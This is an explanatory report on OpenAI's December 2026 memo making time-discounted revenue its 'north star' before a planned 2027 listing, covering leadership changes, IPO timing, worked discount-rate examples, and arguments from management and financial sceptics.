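# OpenAI's decision to make revenue its main measure before its planned stock market listing

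## The memo of 3 December 2026 and the company that received it

On Thursday 3 December 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told staff in a memo that the company's main measure would now be "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future revenue, with later money counted for less than earlier money. He called it the company's "north star", the single number by which all staff should judge their work. Until then, OpenAI, which makes the AI chatbot ChatGPT, had most closely watched weekly users, the number of people who use a product at least once in a week. Brockman presented the change as preparation for OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, which it plans to hold in 2027.

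Bloomberg, which had seen the memo, published the story on Friday 4 December, and CNBC published its own report the same day. OpenAI has not released the text, so outsiders can quote only from those two reports and from accounts that draw on them, chiefly Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, and, on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). These three accounts agree on all the main points, but they all rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation. None of them reports that OpenAI disputed the memo, and the spokesperson's reply in 凤凰网's article is about how fast the business is growing.

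### What OpenAI sells, and to whom

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. It finished converting into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, owns 26%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the rest.

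OpenAI's best-known product is ChatGPT, which is free to use, with fewer limits for subscribers. In December OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, of whom about 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, pay for a subscription, as Faisal reports. Serving the others still costs OpenAI money, because every answer uses compute, the computing capacity it needs to train and run its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* (2026) described the free service as a subsidy to hundreds of millions of people that reduces the company's margins. OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising, and its spokesperson said in December that this business was growing rapidly.

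The other side of the company sells to businesses. Employers buy ChatGPT for their staff, software firms pay to build OpenAI's models into their own products, and programmers use its AI coding tool. The coding tool had 20 million weekly users in August, according to slides that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, showed to employees. The business side has grown faster than the consumer side and became larger during 2026. Friar told investors in August that enterprise was now bigger than consumer, according to a CNBC report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post about OpenAI's management. Brockman said publicly in November that businesses already brought in most of the company's revenue, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* noted that this had happened ahead of schedule.

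Most of the 1.2 billion weekly users don't pay for ChatGPT, while most of OpenAI's revenue comes from companies. A large corporate contract barely changes the user count, and ten million new free users may bring in very little money. By the autumn of 2026, the weekly user count had become a poor guide to OpenAI's income.

### How Brockman came to run daily operations

Brockman is one of OpenAI's founders. When the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Brockman resigned in solidarity within hours, and both men soon returned. For most of the company's history, he was known more as an engineer than as a commercial manager. He gained authority over the business in 2026, and that authority grew as other people left.

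Fidji Simo ran OpenAI's products and had once looked like a possible successor to Altman. When she went on medical leave in the spring, Brockman took over product, including a planned "super app". A reorganisation built around revenue then put him in charge of what OpenAI calls its "scaling" arm, which Parekh, summarising a report in The Verge, describes as virtually every part of the commercial operation. Simo gave up her full-time post in July to focus on her health and became an adviser.

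Two more departures followed in August. Brad Lightcap, for years the chief operating officer and more recently in charge of special projects, said that he was leaving to start something new. Two days later Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months in the job. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, Brockman phoned her that month to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end. The press release about her departure quoted Brockman, not Altman. Altman remains chief executive, and Brockman now reports only to him.

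Observers disagree about what the turnover meant. According to 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), the Financial Times counted nearly six reorganisations in the first seven and a half months of the year and found employees frustrated by them. Two people close to OpenAI told the newspaper that Simo was still talking to staff almost daily, and a person familiar with the company's internal politics described executives competing for Altman's attention. OpenAI responded that Simo was carrying out her advisory role as planned and that the departures were part of simplifying the organisation before the IPO. Brockman told CNBC that the turnover was not "actually that atypical" and that OpenAI's exits attract more attention than other companies'.

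Parekh broadly took the company's side. He read the changes as a deliberate move from "a research lab with celebrity executives" to an operating company with one operator, "pointed at revenue". He wrote that in August, more than three months before the memo, which fits his reading well. The memo also fits the less flattering reading, that Brockman had inherited several departments after a run of exits, since a manager in that position has an obvious use for one number that applies to all of them. Under either reading, the memo had practical authority because it came from Brockman, who already ran product and sales. Staff in those departments would have been taking their priorities from him in any case.

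### The plan to go public

OpenAI's leaders at first disagreed about when to list. Altman wanted an IPO as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Friar doubted that the company would be ready, or that slowing revenue growth could support Altman's plan to spend $600 billion on servers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, which relays reporting by The Information, adds that Friar was excluded from key discussions about infrastructure and capital because of the dispute.

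In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. A confidential filing lets a company submit its draft prospectus, including its accounts, without making it public. This is one reason most figures for OpenAI's finances still come from leaks, remarks to investors or the company's selective announcements. In a statement quoted by Fortune, OpenAI said it had disclosed the filing because "we expect it to leak". It added that it had not settled on a date and that some of the things it wanted to do were probably easier for a private company.

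At about the same time, Altman told staff in an internal message to expect the listing within the next year. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, he wrote that many things could bring the date forward or push it back, and that "filing now gives us optionality if we want to go sooner". By mid-August, the Financial Times's sources thought the listing had probably slipped from 2026 to 2027.

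Friar confirmed this a few days later, telling employees at an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. CNBC reported her remarks, citing two people familiar with them, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) dates the meeting to 19 August. She played down the listing as "a milestone, another fundraise", and said the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March let it choose when to list. Gizmodo noted that Friar had reason to be relaxed, because she had led the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor when it went public. The investor Sam Lessin of Slow Ventures told CNBC that OpenAI "probably can stay private". In early November Brockman repeated in public that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027.

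Three different valuations circulated over these months, and they do not measure the same thing.

- $852 billion is what private investors thought the company was worth in the summer, as The Next Web reported in August.
- $1 trillion is a figure that the press discussed for the listing itself. Fortune calculated in May that at this price Microsoft's stake would be worth about $270 billion and the Foundation's about $260 billion, before the issue of new shares diluted them.
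- $1.25 trillion is the price OpenAI was asking in a private funding round of $20 billion that, by Constantin's account, it was struggling to close at the time of the memo.

Investors had so far accepted only the first of these. The other two were hopes, and the company was trying to persuade investors of the highest when the memo went to staff.

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and earns most of its money from businesses, had announced its own plan for an autumn IPO the week before OpenAI's filing. In August Friar told staff not to mind if Anthropic listed first, saying "we are running our own race". By then Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's for the first time, in the second quarter, and its bankers were promoting what Parekh called the largest IPO in history, at valuations of around $2 trillion. Anthropic completed its listing in November. Faisal calls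 it record-breaking but gives neither the sum raised nor the price, which leaves the bankers' $2 trillion valuation unconfirmed. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish its results every quarter, so investors considering OpenAI's shares will be able to compare the two companies' revenue. They cannot usefully compare weekly users, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

### What Brockman told staff

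In the memo's central instruction, Brockman told staff to aim at revenue directly and stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, because these "require a second step to turn into revenue". A proxy metric is a number that a company tracks because it expects it to lead to what it really wants. For ChatGPT, the second step might be a free user taking out a subscription or looking at an advertisement, or an employee who likes the product at home persuading an employer to buy it. Brockman complained that a team can do very well on a proxy metric without producing any revenue.

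The decision makes user growth a lower priority than revenue. According to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, OpenAI still wants more people to use its products each week. The change should affect decisions where the two aims conflict, such as when a team must choose between a feature that would attract many free users and one that would attract fewer but paying users.

Brockman described the new measure in two different ways. He called the north star "time-discounted revenue", but elsewhere in the memo he wrote that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", which means total sales before costs. Neither measure subtracts the cost of earning the money. In the press, Constantin and Faisal both refer to "near-term revenue", whereas 凤凰网 defines the measure as the value today of all the revenue the company expects in future. Under 凤凰网's definition, a sale five years away still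 counts, by an amount that depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future money is marked down.

Under the memo, everyone should also consider revenue more directly when deciding whether to take on a project. This changes little for a sales team, but product designers and engineers, who might previously have justified a project by how many people it would reach or by its technical interest, must now estimate what it will earn. The published passages don't give a method for making that estimate or name anyone who would check it.

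Brockman also said that most projects should work to a time horizon of something more like six months. "Two years is an eternity in AI", he wrote, adding in brackets that this was especially true of the next two. It is unclear whether he meant that a project should be finished in six months or earning money by then. A product that takes six months to build and three years to pay off would meet the first standard but not the second. He gave the speed of the technology as his reason, which would justify distrusting long plans in general. He did not say, in any passage that has come out, that investors want results sooner.

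Brockman also connected revenue to efficiency, arguing that the more efficiently OpenAI uses its compute, the more of it the company can "put to revenue-generating purposes". If engineers halve the computing work a model needs to answer a question, the same machines can serve twice as many requests, and OpenAI can sell the freed capacity. He treats efficiency as a way to sell more rather than to spend less, which makes good sense while customers are waiting for capacity. If demand fell short, saving compute would still reduce costs but would add nothing to revenue, so staff who followed the new measure to the letter would have no reason to pursue it.

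The memo explicitly keeps two kinds of long-term work. One is using AI to develop drugs. Turning a promising molecule into an approved medicine normally takes many years, so this work could not meet the six-month rule under any reading. The other is research to keep OpenAI's general reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, at the frontier of the field. Brockman described this research as the company's most consistent investment, according to 凤凰网, and Faisal quotes him as calling such models "the most important foundation of two-year revenue".

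That phrase is slightly at odds with the remark about eternity. Brockman told most staff that two years was too far ahead to plan for, then justified the company's largest research effort by what it would earn over two years. The most likely explanation is that he had two groups in mind: product teams, whose plans go out of date with every new model, and the researchers who build the models. Even so, he gave the research a commercial justification as well. In the quoted passages he did not defend frontier models as valuable for science or for OpenAI's mission, though he may have done so elsewhere in the memo.

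Brockman did mention the mission in his remarks on life as a public company. A listing would bring "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics", he wrote. He told staff to welcome the pressures that go with good business discipline but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission", by which OpenAI means making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. This is the only limit he set on the pursuit of revenue in the published passages, and it is a loose one. He gave no example of a pressure that staff should resist, and many pressures could plausibly fit either description. A sales manager might see a demand to release a model before a competitor does as discipline, while a safety researcher might see it as a threat to the mission. In the published passages, Brockman did not say whose view should prevail.

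### The same day's news

On the day the memo went out, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled below the company's own target, and AI shares fell on the news. There is little evidence that Brockman wrote the memo in reply to the article. Constantin places both on the same Thursday but gives no hour for either, and none of the passages quoted from the memo mentions the article or a missed target. A change to how a whole company measures its work is also unlikely to be drafted in an afternoon, and earlier steps had prepared for this one over months: the reorganisation around revenue, Friar's message to investors about business customers, and Brockman's own remarks in November.

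Management did not need the newspaper article to learn about the shortfall, however, because the target was internal and Brockman ran the departments that were missing it. The shortfall may therefore have influenced the memo a good deal even if the article did not. Brockman gave the IPO as his reason, but the shortfall would also have been a reason to focus staff on revenue. The public record does not show how much each reason mattered.

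Responding to the growth figures, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the enterprise business's annualised revenue (its recent pace of sales scaled up to twelve months) had doubled in the third quarter. The spokesperson also cited advertising and new commercial opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity, and said that the company was still very early in realising the technology's economic potential.

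### What OpenAI has not made public

Without the full text, nobody outside the company can tell what else the memo says. Bloomberg and CNBC quoted the passages that were newsworthy, and the memo probably contains qualifications that were not. The unquoted parts may define the new measure precisely or list the pressures Brockman wanted staff to resist.

The discount rate is missing too, as is the number of years ahead that OpenAI counts. With a low rate and a long horizon, time-discounted revenue would favour long-term investment, and a research project that brought in revenue in 2032 could rank above a quick product launch. A high rate would make the measure close to a sales target for the coming year. OpenAI may also have no official rate, and Brockman may have meant the phrase as a rule of thumb that money soon is better than money later.

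No one has reported whether OpenAI ties pay, promotion or budgets to the measure. If the company hands out bonuses and computing capacity much as before, the announcement may lose its effect within a few months. But if managers must show a revenue estimate to get compute for a project, the change will affect even people who never read the memo closely. Compute allocation probably influences OpenAI's staff more than pay does, since a research team can do very little without machines, however well the company pays its members.

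## How time-discounted revenue works as a measure

Brockman's phrase combines "north star", a term from people who ran growth at consumer internet companies, with "time-discounted", a term from finance. The two fit together awkwardly because well-known growth specialists have advised companies to measure what customers get out of a product and treat revenue as the result, while finance specialists usually discount the cash a business generates rather than its sales.

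### Where the north star metric comes from

Sean Ellis, a marketer who worked on growth at Dropbox and other start-ups, did much to spread the idea of a north star metric. He and Yoskovitz explain in *OMTM vs. NSM* that he arrived at the idea by watching what drove long-term growth at those companies and at Facebook and LinkedIn.

In *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course on start-ups that Sam Altman organised in 2014, Alex Schultz explained why a company needs a main measure. Schultz, then a Facebook vice-president managing about 100 people, said he could influence them but not control them. A manager can't sit in on every conversation, but if everyone knows the measure, two engineers arguing about a feature can settle the matter themselves.

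He gave examples from companies where he had worked. Myspace and other social networks used to publish how many people had registered, but Mark Zuckerberg held Facebook's staff to monthly active users, which excluded people who signed up and never came back. eBay used gross merchandise volume, the value of everything people bought through the site, even though outsiders judged the company by its revenue, which was roughly a tenth as large. An eBay team could have met a revenue goal by raising sellers' fees, but to meet a volume goal it had to bring more trade to the site.

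In a later lecture, Schultz accepted that revenue would be a "completely reasonable" goal for a young company. He worried more about a company having several goals at once, because staff who want revenue will show a new user advertisements straight away, staff who want the user to return will show them friends first, and the two groups will obstruct each other. This is a good argument for Brockman's decision to choose one number, but a weaker one for his choice of revenue. Schultz himself preferred monthly active people for consumer internet companies.

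Ellis goes further, saying in an interview excerpted by Refound that revenue "should be a product of doing things" and should not guide day-to-day actions. He and Yoskovitz set three tests for a good north star metric: it reflects the value customers receive, it correlates strongly with revenue growth, and it helps teams make trade-offs. OpenAI's count of weekly users no longer met the second test as sales shifted towards businesses. Revenue meets that test by definition but is a weak measure of the value customers receive.

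OpenAI could have chosen a usage number closer to payment. For years, the clothing service Stitch Fix tracked second orders within a customer's first four months, according to Y Combinator's *Growth Office Hours with Anu Hariharan and Gustaf Alstromer*. The weekly user count's faults are therefore a reason to replace it, but not necessarily with revenue.

### The formula

The standard way to value future money today is:

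PV = Σ Rₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here t is the time from now in years, Rₜ is the revenue the company expects at that time, and r is the yearly discount rate. Σ means that the company discounts each future payment and adds up the results to get PV, the present value. At a rate of 20%, for example, $120 due in a year is worth $100 today.

OpenAI has not published a formula or a discount rate for "time-discounted revenue". The interpretation of the term as a present value appears to come from Bloomberg's report, which both 凤凰网 and Faisal rely on.

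The discount rate matters a great deal. The projects and products below are invented examples. Project A brings in $100 million in six months, and Project B brings in $200 million in two years.

| Discount rate | Value today of A ($100m in six months) | Value today of B ($200m in two years) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about $91m | about $139m |
| 59% | about $79m | about $79m |
| 100% | about $71m | $50m |

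B is clearly better at a discount rate of 20%, the two tie at about 59%, and A is clearly better at 100%. A manager who always chooses A over B is acting as if the rate were above 59%, even if no one has written a rate down. If B brought in $300 million instead, A would come out ahead only at rates above 108%.

Many products earn money over several years, and a high discount rate reduces their value most. Suppose Project C brings in $50 million at the end of each of the next five years, or $250 million in all. At a rate of 20%, that revenue is worth about $150 million today. At 100%, it is worth about $48 million, with $25 million coming from the first year and less than $2 million from the fifth. A team using the 100% rate could ignore all revenue after the third year and still rank its projects in much the same order.

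The formula also requires a forecast for every Rₜ, and the accuracy of the result depends on those forecasts. Some businesses can forecast well. Within 90 days of launching Facebook's self-service advertising product, Schultz's team estimated what an advertiser would be worth over a year. He said the estimate was 97% of the eventual figure, and the team could make it that early because advertisers' behaviour settled quickly. A forecast for an AI product has to allow for events that early customer data can't show, such as a rival releasing a better model in month seven.

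### What could justify a high rate

A rate above 59% is far higher than the 10% or so that an established company might use. The best reason for such a high rate is fast obsolescence, which Brockman's remark about two years being an eternity points to. Suppose OpenAI would normally discount at 20%, and that each year there is roughly a one-in-four chance that a new model makes a given product worthless. Together these are equivalent to a discount rate of 59%. If the yearly chance is 40%, the equivalent rate is 100%. Neither chance seems far-fetched for an AI product in 2026.

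A careful team will already have lowered its revenue forecast to allow for obsolescence, so managers who also apply a high discount rate count the same risk twice. The risk also varies between projects. A new drug can earn money for years under patent, whatever happens to the model that helped to find it, so a rate suited to a chatbot feature would badly undervalue the drug. Brockman exempted drug development and frontier reasoning models from the six-month horizon, which makes sense if he recognised that one rate would not suit every project.

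If forecasts for 2028 revenue are as likely to be too low as too high, they are still right on average, and their uncertainty doesn't justify an extra discount. Managers do have reason to apply one if teams tend to exaggerate distant revenue, which is easy to do when nobody will check the figure for two years.

Scarce cash might also push the discount rate up. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes a flywheel in which compute leads to better models, better models to wider adoption, and adoption to revenue. If early money buys compute that earns a very high return, getting it six months sooner matters. But OpenAI can only spend what is left of its revenue after costs, so this is an argument for discounting cash rather than revenue. The argument also depends on how hard it is to raise money elsewhere. A company that can get funds from investors at a cost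 of 20% a year should take them and build B. OpenAI raised a huge round in March and had trouble closing a much smaller one in December, so its funding position is somewhere between comfortable and desperate.

A company can prefer short projects without having a high discount rate. The comparison of A with B leaves out what A's team does after the first six months. If it can find three more projects just as good, it will have earned $400 million by the time B's team earns $200 million, and at a 20% rate those four payments are worth about $320 million today. The team can also choose each new project knowing what the latest models can do. On this view, the six-month horizon is sensible as long as OpenAI has plenty of good short projects. The argument is weaker when the easy ones run out, or when a short project depends on two years of earlier research.

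### From users to revenue

Brockman objected to weekly users as a measure because turning them into revenue takes a "second step". A rough calculation shows how much can go wrong at that step.

The same gain of 10 million weekly users could bring OpenAI very different amounts of revenue, depending on how many subscribe and how soon. About one in twelve existing users subscribes. If the new users did the same at $20 a month, the price at which OpenAI launched its standard subscription in 2023, they would bring in about $200 million a year. They probably won't subscribe at that rate, though. The keenest customers tend to arrive first, and when a product already has over a billion users, many of the next ones will have less money or less use for it. If 4% subscribe, they would bring in $96 million a year. If 1% do, they would bring in $24 million, and if they take a year to decide, a discount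 rate of 100% halves the present value of that revenue to $12 million.

Revenue depends on price as much as on the number of subscribers. The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*, a summary of remarks by the finance chief, Sarah Friar, mentions a ChatGPT Pro plan at $200. If that is a monthly price, 10,000 new Pro subscribers would also bring in $24 million a year, but they would be too few to notice in a count of 1.2 billion.

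eBay had a similar problem in 2004, and Schultz's account of it supports Brockman. The company paid outside websites for each new user they sent who registered and confirmed an account. It then switched to paying only for those who also bid on, bought or listed something. Confirmed registrations from these websites dropped by about 20% overnight, but the number of new users who actually traded fell by only about 5% and then began to grow much faster. Under the old terms, the websites had sent a person searching for a trampoline to a registration page. Under the new terms, they sent the same person to a page of trampolines. eBay benefited from paying for something closer to what it wanted, although it stopped at trading activity and did not go all the way to revenue.

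Staff will still need proxy metrics when revenue is the main measure. Spotify's *Proxy metric*, a guide to product experiments, describes them as stand-ins for outcomes that take too long to observe, vary too much to detect in a test, or can't be measured. Revenue often has all these faults for a small product team. The team can find out in a week whether people use a new button, but it may need months and a very large test to learn whether the button increases subscriptions. It can almost never learn whether a student's free account led an employer to sign a contract three years later. Even time-discounted revenue is a stand-in when a manager has to use it, because the revenue is still a forecast. Brockman can replace weekly users with a proxy closer to revenue, such as paid seats or renewals.

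### Revenue, gross profit and compute

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of delivering the product, which for AI is mostly compute. Revenue alone does not account for that cost. Two more invented products show how far the two measures can differ.

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100m | $70m |
| Cost of compute | $90m | $20m |
| Gross profit | $10m | $50m |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.11 | $3.50 |

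A manager looking only at revenue would choose X, even though Y leaves five times as much gross profit to pay for everything else.

Brockman's remark about efficiency suggests a way to resolve this conflict, provided that compute is scarce. Suppose OpenAI has only $90 million of compute to allocate. It can spend all of it on X and earn $100 million, or it can spend $20 million on Y, which earns $70 million, and the other $70 million on a smaller version of X, which earns about $78 million. The second option brings in about $148 million in total. Even a company that cares only about revenue would therefore fund Y first, because a fixed supply of compute earns the most when it goes first to whatever brings in the most revenue per dollar of compute.

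OpenAI has presented itself as short of compute, arguing that more capacity would have brought faster adoption and more revenue, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* reported. But its supply is fixed only briefly, because it keeps buying more. Once a team can ask for extra machines, a revenue target no longer gives it a reason to choose between X and Y, and it will want both. It will even want a Product Z that uses $120 million of compute to earn $100 million, since Z raises revenue despite losing $20 million. Whoever approves compute purchases has to use some other measure to reject Z.

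OpenAI's gross profit is much smaller than its revenue. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts the gross margin at 33%, meaning that about $33 of every $100 in revenue is left after direct costs. It puts the cost of inference, the computing work of answering users, at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. The average margin probably hides differences between products. Usage may be one reason. According to The AI Corner's account of Friar's remarks, free users ask about seven questions a day and Pro users are eleven times as engaged. A Pro subscriber who pays ten times the standard price may also use far more compute, so the extra revenue would overstate the extra profit.

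Friar has recommended that business customers use a measure that includes cost. Fortune (2026) reported in July that she calls it "useful intelligence per dollar". A company counts the tasks that AI completes to a set standard, then divides their full cost by that number to get the cost per successful task. It also checks whether people can rely on the results and whether the amount of good work grows faster than cost. Her measure is for buyers of AI, but OpenAI could adapt it by counting the successful tasks it delivers to paying customers for each dollar of compute. That would be closer than revenue to Ellis's idea of a north star.

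Amazon also chose a main financial measure, but a different one from Brockman's. In its 2004 letter to shareholders, it named free cash flow per share as its ultimate financial measure. This is the cash left after running costs and investment, divided by the number of shares. Amazon argued that "shares are worth only the present value of their future cash flows" and that a company can sometimes harm its shareholders by growing its earnings. The same reasoning applies more strongly to revenue, which is further from cash than earnings are. Amazon's measure would also reflect spending on servers and the issue of new shares to pay for them, which matter to OpenAI's future shareholders but are not counted in revenue.

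### What revenue leaves out

Besides compute, revenue leaves out costs such as salaries, sales commissions, legal bills and the training of new models. A team could meet its revenue goal by hiring 200 salespeople whose pay exceeds what they sell.

The measure also leaves out harm to other people, unless that harm makes OpenAI lose customers. If a criminal uses a paid subscription to defraud pensioners, the measure counts the full subscription fee without subtracting the pensioners' losses. Even a fine against OpenAI would not change the total, because revenue is counted before expenses. Bad publicity might reduce it by driving customers away, but that loss would come later, so a high discount rate would shrink it. A company can deal with this by setting rules that no revenue estimate may override, but it has to base them on something other than the measure.

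Revenue doesn't count benefits that nobody pays for. A free user who gets good advice about a lease adds nothing to revenue unless she subscribes or sees an advertisement. Safety research that OpenAI publishes for other companies to use adds nothing either. Brockman acknowledged part of this in the memo. Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, quotes him telling staff that OpenAI would sometimes build first for customers "who can pay" and reach everyone else later. Neely adds that Brockman was clear that the free and cheap plans would stay.

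How much these omissions matter depends on how strictly OpenAI applies the measure. Y Combinator's *Scaling Growth* (2017), the write-up of a panel discussion, includes the strict view that someone whose work could not raise the north star is probably working on the wrong thing. That is reasonable advice for a growth team, but across a whole company with revenue as its north star, it would cast doubt on anyone who studies how criminals misuse the product. Yoskovitz and Ellis take the milder view that a north star should unify a company's other measures, not replace them. Brian Balfour likewise warns in *Don't Let Your North Star Metric Deceive You* that one number captures only one dimension of a business. The published passages of Brockman's memo don't mention any companion measure for profit, safety or public benefit.

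## Three positions on putting revenue first

The people who object to Brockman's choice of revenue disagree about what should replace it. Financial sceptics want OpenAI to judge itself by profit or cash flow. Other critics, many of them former employees, put the company's mission first and would not accept any financial figure as its main goal. OpenAI's managers think revenue pays for the mission and is good evidence that people find the products useful.

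### How the turn to revenue began

The memo continued a change that began in the spring or earlier. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, then the chief revenue officer, had written a memo that favoured business customers over "side quests", a video-game term for optional missions outside the main story. She left in August, but Brockman kept the same priorities.

OpenAI also gave up a well-known consumer product, the video generator Sora. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September, Brockman called Sora amazing technology but said that OpenAI could not put entertainment ahead of its other work. When asked whether ChatGPT's popularity had made the company late to focus on businesses, he saw "some truth" in the criticism that it had been late to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. But he also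 defended the free audience, calling a billion users "an investment" that would pay off as people learned to use what newer models can do.

By December he was less patient, and the memo's six-month horizon left little room for investments of that kind.

### First reactions to the memo

Neely, a business adviser, published one of the few signed responses on 8 December. He told companies that buy AI to treat the memo as a sign that OpenAI is changing who it builds for. In his view, every fast-growing supplier reaches this point, usually when capital stops being cheap. His explanation of why OpenAI acted is close to the financial sceptics', but he doesn't condemn the decision. He advises buyers to settle the price at each renewal, which features belong to which plan, how long they are committed and how easily they can take their data elsewhere.

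News outlets disagreed about what Brockman was asking for. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) described a push for short-term revenue instead of more users. International Business Times' *OpenAI Tells Employees to Embrace Wall Street Pressure Ahead of 2027 IPO* (2026) described a shift towards "revenue growth and profitability", but Brockman did not go as far as "profitability" in any quoted passage. 凤凰网, relaying Bloomberg, linked the change to competition with Anthropic and the need for stronger sales before the listing.

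Critics who put the mission first appear to have published little or nothing about the memo in its first days. Their arguments, and most of those made by financial sceptics, come from earlier disputes over OpenAI's spending, advertising, safety work and legal structure. Management's case also comes largely from statements Brockman and Friar made before December.

### Management's case for revenue

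Brockman's argument for putting revenue first starts from his claim, made to Stratechery, that chat as a product is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models". A person who uses ChatGPT in place of a search engine may get little benefit from a better model, while a company that gives the model a week's worth of programming will notice the improvement and may well pay more for it. The weekly user count doesn't reflect this difference. Spending is better evidence than visits that people value what OpenAI's research produces, because they could have spent the money on something else.

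In a 2026 interview, Brockman also called compute a revenue centre. Companies usually treat computing as a cost centre, a department that spends money without bringing any in, and try to keep it small. Brockman thinks the opposite is true of OpenAI. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), a podcast interview from the summer, he argued that there would never be enough compute to satisfy demand. If customers are always waiting, each new machine lets OpenAI make sales that it would otherwise have lost.

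Friar has made the same argument. Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI’s Executives Divided on its IPO?* quotes her calling compute "the big competitive weapon" and saying that more of it will lead to "more revenue, more cash flow". Brockman acted on this belief well before he ran the commercial side. In October 2025 he and Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, announced a partnership for about six gigawatts of computing, roughly three times what the Hoover Dam can generate. Su told Fortune (2025) that Brockman's insistence on thinking big had been essential to the deal.

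Management sees this compute as necessary to the mission as well as to sales. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had trained Astra, its new model, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. A company with less money could afford less of that work. Investors will not fund this spending indefinitely. Friar said that "at our scale, raising equity forever doesn't make any sense." She expects a listed OpenAI to borrow more of what it needs, and lenders want to see income that can repay them.

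Revenue also helps managers choose between good ideas. In an April podcast, a transcript of which Versolexis published, Brockman put two products at the top of OpenAI's list: a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. He said the company would not have enough compute even for those two. Any other project would therefore have to take machines from them. Nearly every team proposing one can truthfully say it would help somebody, so usefulness alone doesn't settle who gets the machines. Revenue gives managers a common scale for comparing a coding tool with a video generator, and a reason to stop work that people admire but few will pay for.

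Brockman does not think that putting revenue first changes OpenAI's purpose. He told Stratechery that no existing corporate structure fully captures what the company has to do, and that it has changed its structure several times while keeping an "invariant" mission. On this view, the new measure is another change in how OpenAI pursues that mission.

He also gave health as an example of work that serves the mission and can earn money. About 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, he said, and OpenAI is building one product for clinicians and another for hospitals. Together they might help clinical trials find patients who would otherwise never hear of them, which would benefit the patients and speed up drug development.

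The same reasoning can justify serving paying customers first. Brockman expects intelligence that sells at a premium today to become a commodity. If he is right, companies that pay a high price for a new ability help fund the research, and everyone else gets that ability later for much less or for free. A company that did not charge those early customers would have less to give away afterwards.

### The financial sceptics' case for profit or cash flow

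Managers can easily raise revenue while reducing profit and cash flow, either by cutting prices below cost or by spending more to win a customer than that customer will ever pay. The sceptics think this matters more at OpenAI than at most companies because OpenAI already burns a lot of cash.

WeWork, which rented out shared offices, is a precedent that worries investors. In 2018 its revenue doubled to about $1.8 billion, but it lost slightly more than that. When it published its accounts for a planned IPO in 2019, investors balked, and it withdrew the offering within seven weeks.

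Analysts at PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, made a cautious version of the argument in the second quarter of 2026. They agreed that OpenAI, with roughly $2 billion of revenue a month, was "an extraordinary business" by any conventional measure, but they worried about its spending commitments, which they called its "obligation stack". They also warned that the first big AI company to list would define "what 'good' looks like" for investors, and that Anthropic had "materially cleaner unit economics", meaning it kept more of the revenue from each sale. Anthropic has since listed first. Higher revenue will not be enough for OpenAI if shareholders can see that Anthropic loses much less money earning a similar amount.

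Outsiders can learn little about those commitments from OpenAI's balance sheet. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, June 2026) reports that the company had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter, and argues that such clean figures would raise questions before a listing. A company that rents its machines can own few servers and have no debt, and still have committed to enormous future payments for computing, which its revenue would not show either.

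Some sceptics distrust the revenue figures. In October, Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about what he calls the AI bubble, attacked annualised revenue in *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026). He chose the title to liken the measure to the accounts of Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions in a month or a quarter and adds a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on recent usage. Part of the total is therefore a forecast, and investors have complained that they want a clearer picture.

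Private companies do not have to publish quarterly filings. Big Technology, a technology newsletter, noted in late 2025 that without them, outsiders had to judge OpenAI's financial responsibility by what its executives said. If those executives now talk mainly about revenue, outsiders will hear even less about costs.

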